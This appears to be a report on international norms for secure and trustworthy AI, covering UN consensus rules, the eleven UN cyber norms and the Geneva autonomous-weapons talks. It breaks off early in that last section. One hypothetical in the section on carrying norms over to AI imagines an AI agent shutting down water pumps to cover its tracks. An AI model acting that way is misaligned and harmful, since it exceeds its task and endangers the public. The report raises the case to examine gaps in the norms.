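# International norms for secure and trustworthy AI and the search for consensus in Geneva

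## What a norm is and how to test whether states agree on one

International norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how governments and companies should build, secure and use AI systems. They may be written into UN resolutions, summit declarations, technical standards or treaties, and some are unwritten. Written norms are plentiful. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, put the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 by November 2025. Many countries, however, take no part in the prominent ones. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

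Much of the negotiating happens in Geneva, where the host, Switzerland, is outside the main rival camps. The UN chose the city for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Diplomats met there in November 2026 for a conference on autonomous weapons, and Switzerland will host an AI summit there in June 2027.

It is hard to tell whether any of this amounts to agreement, because governments let texts they dislike be adopted, sign declarations and then do nothing about them, and often follow rules that nobody negotiated. The answer depends on how one defines a norm and on what a body's rules require for a text to count as adopted.

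### Norms, laws, standards and company policies

Political scientists mostly define norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", a definition by Peter Katzenstein that Maurer and Healey (2016) quote in their work on cyber norms. The expectation has to be collective, so one government cannot create a norm by announcing it. It concerns proper behaviour, so a breach brings disapproval and not just surprise. It applies to a particular kind of actor, such as a state, an army or a company that trains AI models.

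The case of commercial espionage shows that a state cannot create a norm just by announcing it. The US government publicly opposed hacking foreign companies for profit, but this did not create a norm, according to the political scientist Martha Finnemore in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017). A norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20, the group of large economies, agreed to it.

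Parliaments and treaty conferences make laws, and courts may enforce them, whereas a norm works through reputation, habit and the wish to belong. Laws and norms often coincide, but Maurer and Healey point out that a law nobody follows reflects no collective expectation, and so no norm. Finnemore's example of such a law without a norm is Saudi Arabia's signing of the UN convention against discrimination against women. Many strong norms, such as programmers' shared ideas of good software, have no legal standing.

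A technical standard is a document in which specialists set out how to do or measure something, such as how to run a test or what a log file must contain. A company can follow a standard for convenience without thinking it wrong to do otherwise. But standards can also express norms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary cybersecurity framework, and Finnemore notes that its wide uptake helped firms signal good intentions to business partners and governments. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it at any time. The policy becomes a norm if customers, rivals and regulators come to expect the same of every developer.

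AI texts contain many principles, which Finnemore also distinguishes from norms. A principle states a goal, such as her example "information ought to be free", while a norm specifies which actor should do what. She thinks diplomats find principles easier to agree on because a principle can leave each actor's obligations vague, while a norm gives others a standard to hold a government to.

UN negotiators use "norm" more loosely than scholars do. Maurer and Healey observe that in the cybersecurity talks the word came to mean a voluntary, non-binding commitment in a report by government experts. States have approved the wording of such a norm, but their approval does not show whether anyone actually holds the expectation it describes.

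### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how such expectations take hold. It divides the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, people with strong views about proper conduct, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. For example, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who had witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough governments are persuaded, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt the norm quickly and often without any campaign at home. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

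A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate from past cases that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach that share, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states had granted it. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. It had the support of 60 states by May 1997, again roughly a third, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 states had joined the treaty by that December. A third of the UN's current 193 members is about 65 states.

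Finnemore and Sikkink offered the figure as a tentative hypothesis, and they conceded that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The figure is the minimum support that successful norms had, so reaching 65 supporters does not guarantee that a norm will win the rest. They also stress that many norms never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery.

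Which states adopt a norm matters as much as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can still spread without the agreement of every critical state, as the land mine ban did even though the United States stayed out of the treaty.

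For advanced AI, the critical states are mainly the United States and China. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, according to which American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. A rule on training large models could therefore win the support of 150 governments, more than twice the tipping point, and apply to almost none of the computers used for that training. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons in 2017, when a UN conference voted 122 to 1, with one abstention, to adopt a treaty prohibiting them. No nuclear-weapon state had taken part in the negotiations.

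*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) lists three tools for spreading a norm between governments: incentives, persuasion and socialisation. Persuasion dominates early, when campaigners have to convince people that something ordinary is wrong, as the land mine campaign did with graphic pictures of injuries. Socialisation takes over in the cascade, and much of it is imitation. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments copy their peers because they want to look legitimate abroad and at home, to belong, and to think well of themselves.

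Incentives and pressure work best on those who need something. The World Bank, for example, has leverage over poor states that it lacks over rich ones, and networks of campaigners can rarely do more than argue with a great power. States can also put pressure on each other. Finnemore says the US indictment of five Chinese hackers in May 2014 was partly meant to stop people assuming that state-sponsored theft of trade secrets was acceptable. The two governments reached an agreement on the subject the following year.

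Similar rules in two countries do not prove that a norm has spread from one to the other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists in which governments disclose the AI systems they use, notes that two of the registers it compares may look alike because one government copied the other, because both faced the same administrative problem, or because there are a limited number of ways to describe an AI system.

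### What "safe, secure and trustworthy" covers

The UN General Assembly defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that recurs in UN texts, in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 21 March. The resolution defines the three adjectives together, as describing systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. The definition excludes military systems.

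That list omits resistance to attack, which is odd for a definition of "secure". Later in the resolution, the Assembly does encourage states to invest in safeguards, including "artificial intelligence systems security", and to let users and outsiders report vulnerabilities. Engineers would start with resistance to attack. Finnemore and Hollis define cybersecurity as the protection of information and communication technologies from unauthorised access. This definition excludes accidents, because it presupposes an adversary, and the content of what people send, because it concerns only the technology itself. Computer scientists sort the damage from attacks into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, stealing a copy of a trained model breaches its confidentiality, tampering with its training data breaches its integrity, and knocking the service offline removes its availability.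 AI security, as used here, also includes protecting everyone else from attacks made with AI.

Some governments want security norms to cover political speech as well as technology. Finnemore contrasts the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that supports free expression on the internet, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia and promotes norms for limiting subversive political speech. A government that shares the Shanghai group's view may treat a chatbot that criticises the leadership as a security problem, whereas one that shares the coalition's view would see the state's power to silence the chatbot as the problem.

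"Trustworthy" is even less precise. One workable meaning is that a developer can show with evidence that a system is safe, reliable, fair and accountable. But evidence of fairness requires a measure of fairness, and the UN AI Advisory Body found that the bodies writing AI standards have no agreed definitions of common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. The 2024 resolution also leaves each state to promote such systems in line with its own priorities and its "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". A government can therefore sincerely endorse the term and continue to apply its own meaning.

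### Geneva and its decision rules

Most of the bodies that deal with these questions are close together in Geneva. The city hosts the UN's main European office, the Conference on Disarmament, the talks on conventional weapons, the ITU, the Human Rights Council, the UN human rights office and the ICRC. According to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Facts and figures about International Geneva*, 185 UN member states keep permanent missions there. This saves money for poor or small states, which can follow weapons, telecommunications and human rights from one modest office, without large embassies in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. The Commonwealth Secretariat opened subsidised premises in January 2011 for small members that could not otherwise afford a mission. But the head of that office told Genève internationale in a 2013 interview that only 32 of the Commonwealth's 54 members had a base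 in the city. In *Commonwealth Small States at the UN Human Rights Council*, the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative counted four diplomats each in the missions of Fiji and Mauritius, to cover more than 20 agencies and organisations.

Delegates may work under different rules for what counts as agreement. Unanimity, the strictest, requires every participant to say yes. UN consensus, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) describe it in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, requires only that no state formally objects, and asking for a vote counts as objecting. For example, delegations at a 2018 conference on small arms approved the final document by 98 votes to none, but it was not a consensus text in the strict sense because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and those paragraphs had gone to a vote.

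More commonly, states join a consensus on words they do not accept. The mildest way to say so is an explanation of position. In 2013 Britain and France joined consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development, then told the committee that the "symbiotic relationship" the resolution posited between the two seemed questionable to them. A stronger step is to dissociate, which means letting the text pass while declaring oneself not bound by it. Russia and Belarus did this with a global framework on managing ammunition. After long negotiations over how to record the result, the working group wrote that it had adopted its report "without a vote" rather than "by consensus".

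Adoption without a vote can hide disagreement. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, without a vote. Minutes earlier it had voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider a Russian amendment, and Russia distanced itself from the Pact.

A recorded vote reveals such differences because the UN publishes how each state voted. Any member can request one in the General Assembly. Committees differ widely in how often they vote. The Assembly's legal committee nearly always works by consensus, while its disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the 80th session and held another 160 votes on individual paragraphs. Whether by vote or by consensus, the Assembly adopts recommendations that do not bind states. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations,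 gives this as a reason for seeking consensus, since wide agreement is the Assembly's best hope that states will carry out a resolution.

Sometimes governments bypass the universal forum and open a text for signature by any state that is willing. Canada and Norway hosted talks of this kind on land mines in 1996 and 1997, and the rules at Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus could not be reached. States outside the process could not block the treaty and were not bound by it.

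The bodies that write technical standards have their own definition of consensus. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies and not governments, define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Under their current directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), each committee's leadership judges whether opposition meets that description. Objectors have a right to be heard, but their opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the chair can note it and proceed.

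The draft later goes to a ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If only active members vote, the second condition is stricter. With 40 votes, for example, 27 in favour would meet the first condition, but the draft needs 30 to meet the second.

### What the veto costs and what it buys

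Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty by objecting at the final negotiating conference in March 2013. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for the treaty should count as consensus anyway, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

A rule that lets any single state block a text pushes drafters toward weaker wording. Suppose a sentence is strict enough that each of 193 states has a 99 per cent chance of accepting it. If the states decided independently, the chance that none of them objected would be 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14 per cent. If softer wording raised each state's chance to 99.9 per cent, the figure would rise to about 82 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, either version would almost certainly pass. Real governments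 move in blocs, so the strict sentence has better odds than 14 per cent, but drafters still have to soften the wording until the most reluctant state can accept it, however many other states support the text.

Ebo and Prizeman, both officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, record the complaint that consensus has become a de facto veto and can produce a "lowest common denominator" result. The Conference on Disarmament, which requires consensus even on its programme of work, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that when one delegation blocks consensus, others who share its view can keep quiet, so nobody learns how large the opposition is. Governments have met the same veto in AI diplomacy, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

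One reason to keep the consensus rule is that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with drawing militarily significant countries into the convention that hosts the autonomous weapons talks, including some that doubt the need for new rules. Consensus wording also becomes "agreed language", which negotiators can reuse in later texts without reopening the argument. They are less likely to reuse wording that passed by vote or from which a state has dissociated itself. On security matters, an outvoted state can also decline to comply. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons was adopted under rules that gave no state a veto, and the states that have the weapons have not joined it.

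A majority vote can produce a weak text, just as consensus can. Nor does a vote always mean that agreement has collapsed. Ebo and Prizeman think a text with broad majority support can be worth more than a diluted consensus, provided one also looks at who abstained. The distinction between voting and consensus now matters for AI because the General Assembly adopted its AI texts without a vote in 2024 but held divided votes in 2026.

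### Four tests

None of these facts alone settles whether states agree. The four tests below were devised for this report, and no UN body uses them. Each measures something different, so a text can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Procedure: did any state object, ask for a vote or dissociate itself?
2. Support: how many states back the text, and are the critical ones among them?
3. Precision: could an outsider recognise a breach?
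4. Practice: did laws, budgets or conduct change afterwards?

The minimum for support is roughly a third of UN members, subject to the reservations already given. States that stay silent during a consensus adoption count as weak supporters, and a state that dissociates itself from a paragraph does not count as supporting that paragraph.

The test for precision follows Finnemore's distinction between principles and norms. A sentence passes if it names an actor and an act clearly enough that two observers with different politics would usually agree on whether the actor had done it. Finnemore and Sikkink report research suggesting that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous ones. This is a problem for negotiations that require consensus, which tends to make wording less clear. At the global level, few sentences about AI pass the test. *Architecture Without an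 Architect?* (2026), a review of the state of AI governance, identifies the absence of red lines as the gap in global governance, above all for AI that people could neither control nor contain.

Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from behaviour, because if conduct were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether norms change conduct. They look for justifications as evidence of a norm. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them; otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. The practice test therefore measures whether an agreement has had effects, not whether a norm exists. It should distinguish a state that breaks a rule and feels obliged to give reasons from one that ignores the rule.

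Suppose the General Assembly adopts a resolution under which states "should take appropriate steps, in line with national circumstances, to keep advanced AI models secure". Nobody asks for a vote and nobody dissociates, so the text passes on procedure. All 193 members, including the United States and China, have gone along with it, so it passes on support. It fails on precision because each government decides which steps are appropriate, so none can be shown to have failed to take them. Three years later, a researcher finds nine states that have passed a law or funded a new office. The text still fails on practice, because six of the nine already had the bill in parliament before the resolution, and neither the United States nor China has changed anything.

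Now suppose the drafters had instead asked each state to make developers report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within 72 hours. This sentence passes the test of precision because an outsider could check whether a state had done it. Suppose also that the United States and China call for a vote, and the result is 131 in favour, 9 against, 38 abstentions and 15 absent. The sentence then fails the test of procedure because it went to a vote. It has the support of twice as many states as it needs, but not of the two where most of the models are.

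The main objection to the practice test is that it requires results too soon. Suffrage campaigners worked for more than eighty years before their norm reached its tipping point, and anyone applying the test in 1880 would have dismissed their effort as a failure. On this view, if a two-year-old AI resolution fails the test for lack of results, that is due more to its age than to any flaw in it.

This is partly right, so a norm that fails the test of practice should be recorded as "not yet", with the date. But the land mine ban shows that a norm can take hold in less than eighty years. Some signs of practice also appear early. A government that means to act on a text can put a bill before parliament, add a line to a budget or issue new instructions to an agency within a year or two, long before anyone can tell whether the norm has taken hold. Delay also matters more for AI than it did for the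 vote. The right to vote was worth as much in 1930 as in 1848, but a rule for securing today's models that takes effect in forty years will come long after people have stopped running them.

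## UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace

The UN's norms for cyberspace are the closest completed precedent for norms on AI, because rival governments negotiated them for a digital technology they were using against one another. The General Assembly took up the subject in 1998 at Russia's request. From 2004, it set up six groups of governmental experts, which are small bodies of state representatives that draft reports by consensus, and two working groups open to every member state. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a study by Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that four of the six expert groups and both working groups reached consensus.

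### The eleven norms

The expert group of 2010 agreed on little more than that governments should keep talking about norms. The group of 2013 went further and accepted that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. This was a real concession by Russia and China, which had argued for new rules. In 2015 a group of twenty states, with the United States, Russia and China among them, recommended eleven voluntary norms. In short form, states should:

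- (a) cooperate to make digital technology more stable and secure;
- (b) weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident;
- (c) not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- (d) help one another to prosecute terrorists and criminals who operate online;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public;
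- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if it asks;
- (i) protect the supply chain and try to stop the spread of malicious tools;
- (j) encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
- (k) not attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own to attack others.

Only norms (c), (f) and (k) in the 2015 report are prohibitions. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all member states, without a vote, to be guided by the report. *UN Norms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, and ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New "Global Mechanism" at the UN* both describe the 2015 agreement as the high point of these talks, and states have added no norms since.

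### The failure of 2017 and the rival groups

The next expert group, of 25 states, ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, not about the eleven norms. They disagreed above all about whether to mention self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Cuba's expert objected that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and let states treat a cyberattack as an armed attack and respond with force. Russia and China reportedly took a similar view. The American expert, Michele Markoff, said that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

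In late 2018 the General Assembly voted to create two groups on the same subject. A Russian resolution, which passed by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, set up a working group open to all members. An American resolution, which passed by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions, set up a group of 25 experts. Dozens of states voted for both. Each group adopted a report by consensus in 2021, although the split had looked like the end of a common process. The working group, led by the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, did so in March and the experts in May. That December, Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming the two reports, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, which meant that all 193 members had endorsed norms written by twenty states.

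To reach agreement on humanitarian law, the experts of 2021 noted that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats this formula. The experts left the question of how and when the principles apply for further study.

### The 2025 report

A second working group met from 2021 to July 2025, continuing through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States made 3,210 statements over its eleven sessions but left the list of norms unchanged. Western governments wanted to focus on implementing the existing norms, while another group of countries wanted to keep working on new ones. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, negotiators softened the language on additional norms and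 kept a draft checklist of practical steps for further discussion instead of adopting it, despite its broad support.

The final report is less precise about critical sectors than a passage all states had accepted a year earlier. It leaves out that passage's list of health, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water. El Salvador complained about the omission in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025).

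Other governments used the same compendium to record their reservations about the text they had accepted. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender and the UN's development goals. Russia joined the consensus but described the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to cyberspace as unacceptable, and again called for a treaty. Cuba still rejected the application of humanitarian law to cyberspace, eight years after the 2017 talks collapsed.

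The working group did better on practical arrangements. In May 2024 it launched a directory of contacts that governments can use to reach one another during an incident. It also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

### The Global Mechanism and AI

The Global Mechanism, which is open to all UN members and decides by consensus, began work in New York in March 2026. It runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary and meetings of two thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. At the first plenary, in July 2026, states adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection, but they argued about who should appoint the people running the thematic groups and about the participation of outside organisations. A single state can keep such an organisation out of the plenary without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the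 UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants.

The same analysis raises the concern that a permanent body has no deadline to push delegations toward agreement, whereas the working groups produced agreed texts partly because their mandates were about to expire. On the other hand, delegations no longer have to spend time negotiating what comes next. The old dispute has continued in the new forum. In March, only China insisted that developing the framework mattered as much as implementing it, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. In July, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session.

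AI comes up in these talks mainly as a threat. In the 2025 report, states noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier, for example through AI-generated malware, and stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Both points appear in the chapter on threats, and none of the eleven norms mentions AI. Russia objected to treating AI as a separate topic, arguing that splitting up the agenda would widen the technological gap between states.

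At the July plenary, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that described AI as a way to automate the search for vulnerabilities and speed up attacks, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's other work on AI. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Mechanism's two thematic groups hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. One will discuss emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the basic skills and institutions that states need to protect it.

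### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Under norm (f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support a cyber operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. The norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can also consider itself in compliance. In wartime, for instance, humanitarian law permits attacks on military objectives, and a power station that supplies an army may be one. The norm therefore leaves unresolved the dispute that caused the 2017 talks to fail. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical.

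Governments find it hard to report that they have refrained from something. Britain came close in 2023, when its National Cyber Force published the principles that it says keep its operations accountable, precise and calibrated. Most governments report on defence instead, such as new security duties for operators of power grids and hospitals. At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that the United States wanted off limits to cyberattacks, the closest states have come to a negotiated list of protected targets. Talks on ransomware followed, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of the criminal group REvil. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a month later ended that cooperation.

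Attacks continued after the experts agreed on the norms in July 2015. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017 and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off users in Ukraine and disrupted the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed an attack on Iranian steelworks. Press reports have linked the group to Israel, which has not confirmed any role.

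Read literally, norm (f) does not cover the Volt Typhoon case, because it forbids damage and impairment but not intrusion alone. In February 2024, American agencies reported that this Chinese state-sponsored group had been inside the networks of US energy, water and transport operators, in some cases for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied the allegation.

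### Reporting vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker into a system. Under norm (j), states should encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them responsibly, and should share what they know about remedies, to limit the threat to technology and the infrastructure that depends on it. The norm does not explicitly require states to disclose flaws that their own intelligence services have found. This gap had serious consequences in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and used until someone stole and published its tool. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain and the United States attributed the attack to North Korea.

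States have much to report under this norm. In November 2017, the United States published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. It later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, without saying how many it had kept. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Netherlands told the July 2026 plenary that it had helped partner countries write disclosure policies.

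Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs its own hacking operations. China can claim that it encourages reporting more forcefully than anyone, and the United States can claim the same of its disclosures. Both keep access to flaws they could use for attack, and neither has grounds under the text of norm (j) to accuse the other of a breach.

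### Do the norms matter if states break them?

Sceptics can point out that the same states endorse norm (f) in New York and break it elsewhere, usually without a penalty that changes their behaviour. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cases of cyber operations since 2013 and found that states mostly preferred silence and ambiguity about the law. Victims seldom said which rule the attacker had broken. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to devise norms.

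In 2016, Finnemore and Hollis took a more patient view, arguing that rivals can agree on what conduct is acceptable while disagreeing about why, and that a breach does not refute a norm if others treat it as a breach. Their later article, *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), argued that public accusations can build norms because an accuser has to say what was wrong with the conduct. Governments have since become more explicit in their accusations. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in July 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations, and the White House said that Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public.

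An exchange on the last day of the July 2026 plenary partly supports this view. Italy had spoken of attacks on civilian infrastructure in Ukraine. Russia called such accusations baseless and complained that Ukraine was attacking civilian infrastructure in Russia. Ukraine answered that states attribute attacks publicly to protest jointly against malicious behaviour. None of the three claimed that such attacks were acceptable.

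A state's denial that it broke a norm is weaker evidence of the norm than an attempt to justify the breach. The United States could not hide its mines in Korea, so it had to explain them. A state that hacks a power grid can deny it and go on endorsing the norm, and states denied hacking long before the UN norms were agreed in 2015. Whatever restraint states show cannot be credited to the norms either. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, before the eleven norms existed. There is fairly good evidence that the norms have given governments a common language for condemning attacks, but little evidence that they have prevented any.

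### Microsoft's treaty and the Geneva Manual

Companies own most of the systems under attack, and one of them, Microsoft, proposed stronger rules. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to attack technology companies or civilian infrastructure in peacetime, and would report vulnerabilities to manufacturers instead of stockpiling them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

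Governments never opened negotiations on Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention. Those with offensive cyber programmes were reluctant to give up their stockpiles, and Western diplomats had spent years resisting a cyber treaty because they expected Russia and China to use one to control online content. Some also disliked a company drafting obligations for states. Microsoft turned to industry instead, and in April 2018 it and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses.

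The Swiss foreign ministry took a more modest approach in 2018, when it launched the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace. The Dialogue brings together companies, security researchers and civil society groups to work out what the UN norms mean for them. Microsoft, China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky took part in its early work on secure products. Its *Geneva Manual*, first published in December 2023, begins with norms (i) and (j) and divides (j) into tasks for different groups. Manufacturers should give people a way to report flaws and then fix them, researchers should report flaws responsibly, and customers should install the fixes. Later work covered critical infrastructure. The *Manual* is voluntary and nobody checks whether companies follow it, but unlike norm (j), it sets out what companies should do.

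### What carries over to AI

Some of the UN norms already apply to AI as written. Norm (f), on damage to critical infrastructure, applies whatever tools the attacker uses, so it covers a state that attacks a power grid with malware written by AI. But it is worded as if a person chose the target. If an intelligence agency told an AI agent to collect information from a water company, and the agent shut down the pumps to cover its tracks, the agency could say that it never intended any damage, and the norm covers only intentional damage. Norm (j), on reporting and fixing vulnerabilities, needs more work. A software company can usually fix a flaw by changing some code, but a weakness in a trained model may be spread across billions of numbers, and further training may only make it appear less often. Those who report and repair such weaknesses would have to agree on what counts as a remedy.

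Private ownership matters more for AI than for state conduct in cyberspace. Governments are responsible for state cyberattacks, so norms for governments address the right party. With advanced AI, companies own the leading systems and decide how to train, test and release them. States can bind these companies only through national law, so a norm will not change what the companies do unless it leads to such laws. A process in which one government can exclude an expert organisation is also a poor model for AI, where most of the expertise is private.

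The pace of the cyber talks would also be a handicap in talks on AI, because leading developers replace their models within months. States took 17 years to get from the first resolution to the eleven norms, and in the 11 years since, they have not managed to adopt a checklist for them.

Attribution is difficult in both fields, but in different ways. A cyberattack has a victim with good reason to investigate and complain, but a state that secretly trains a dangerous model has not yet harmed anyone, so a norm against doing so would need inspectors or another way to see inside data centres. When an attack is made with AI, a company that runs the model on its own servers may have records of who used it, but it has none if the attacker downloaded the model and runs it privately.

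### The four tests

States have reaffirmed the eleven norms by consensus several times, so the norms meet the procedural test. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs in 2025, but those paragraphs did not concern the norms. The 2018 votes were about which forum should discuss state conduct in cyberspace.

Support for the UN cyber norms also carries over to AI norms based on them. All 193 UN member states back the cyber norms, including the United States, China and Russia. Much of that support is weak because it consists only of not objecting, but the most important states negotiated the text themselves.

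The norms vary in precision. Norm (k) comes closest to being precise enough, because it identifies a specific target that states must not attack. Norm (f) would apply to a peacetime attack that blacked out a city, if anyone could prove who did it. In other cases, its reference to international law and each state's freedom to define critical infrastructure leave too much room for interpretation. Norm (j) is not precise enough, since China and the United States can run opposite systems and both claim to follow it.

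As of December 2026, norm (f) is not yet established in practice. Governments cite it against one another, and attacks on infrastructure continue. Norm (j) is better reflected in laws and published procedures, though it is hard to say how many of them are due to the UN. Before 2015, for example, the United States already had an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

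## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. One example is a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most participating governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States oppose one. In the cyber talks, by contrast, Russia asked for a treaty and Western governments resisted.

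### The convention and its protocols

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or that strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The rules on particular weapons are mostly in five protocols, separate agreements that each party can join or decline, as long as it joins at least two. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

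The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol, a mandate or even a meeting's agenda. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had put them into general use, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite that precedent.

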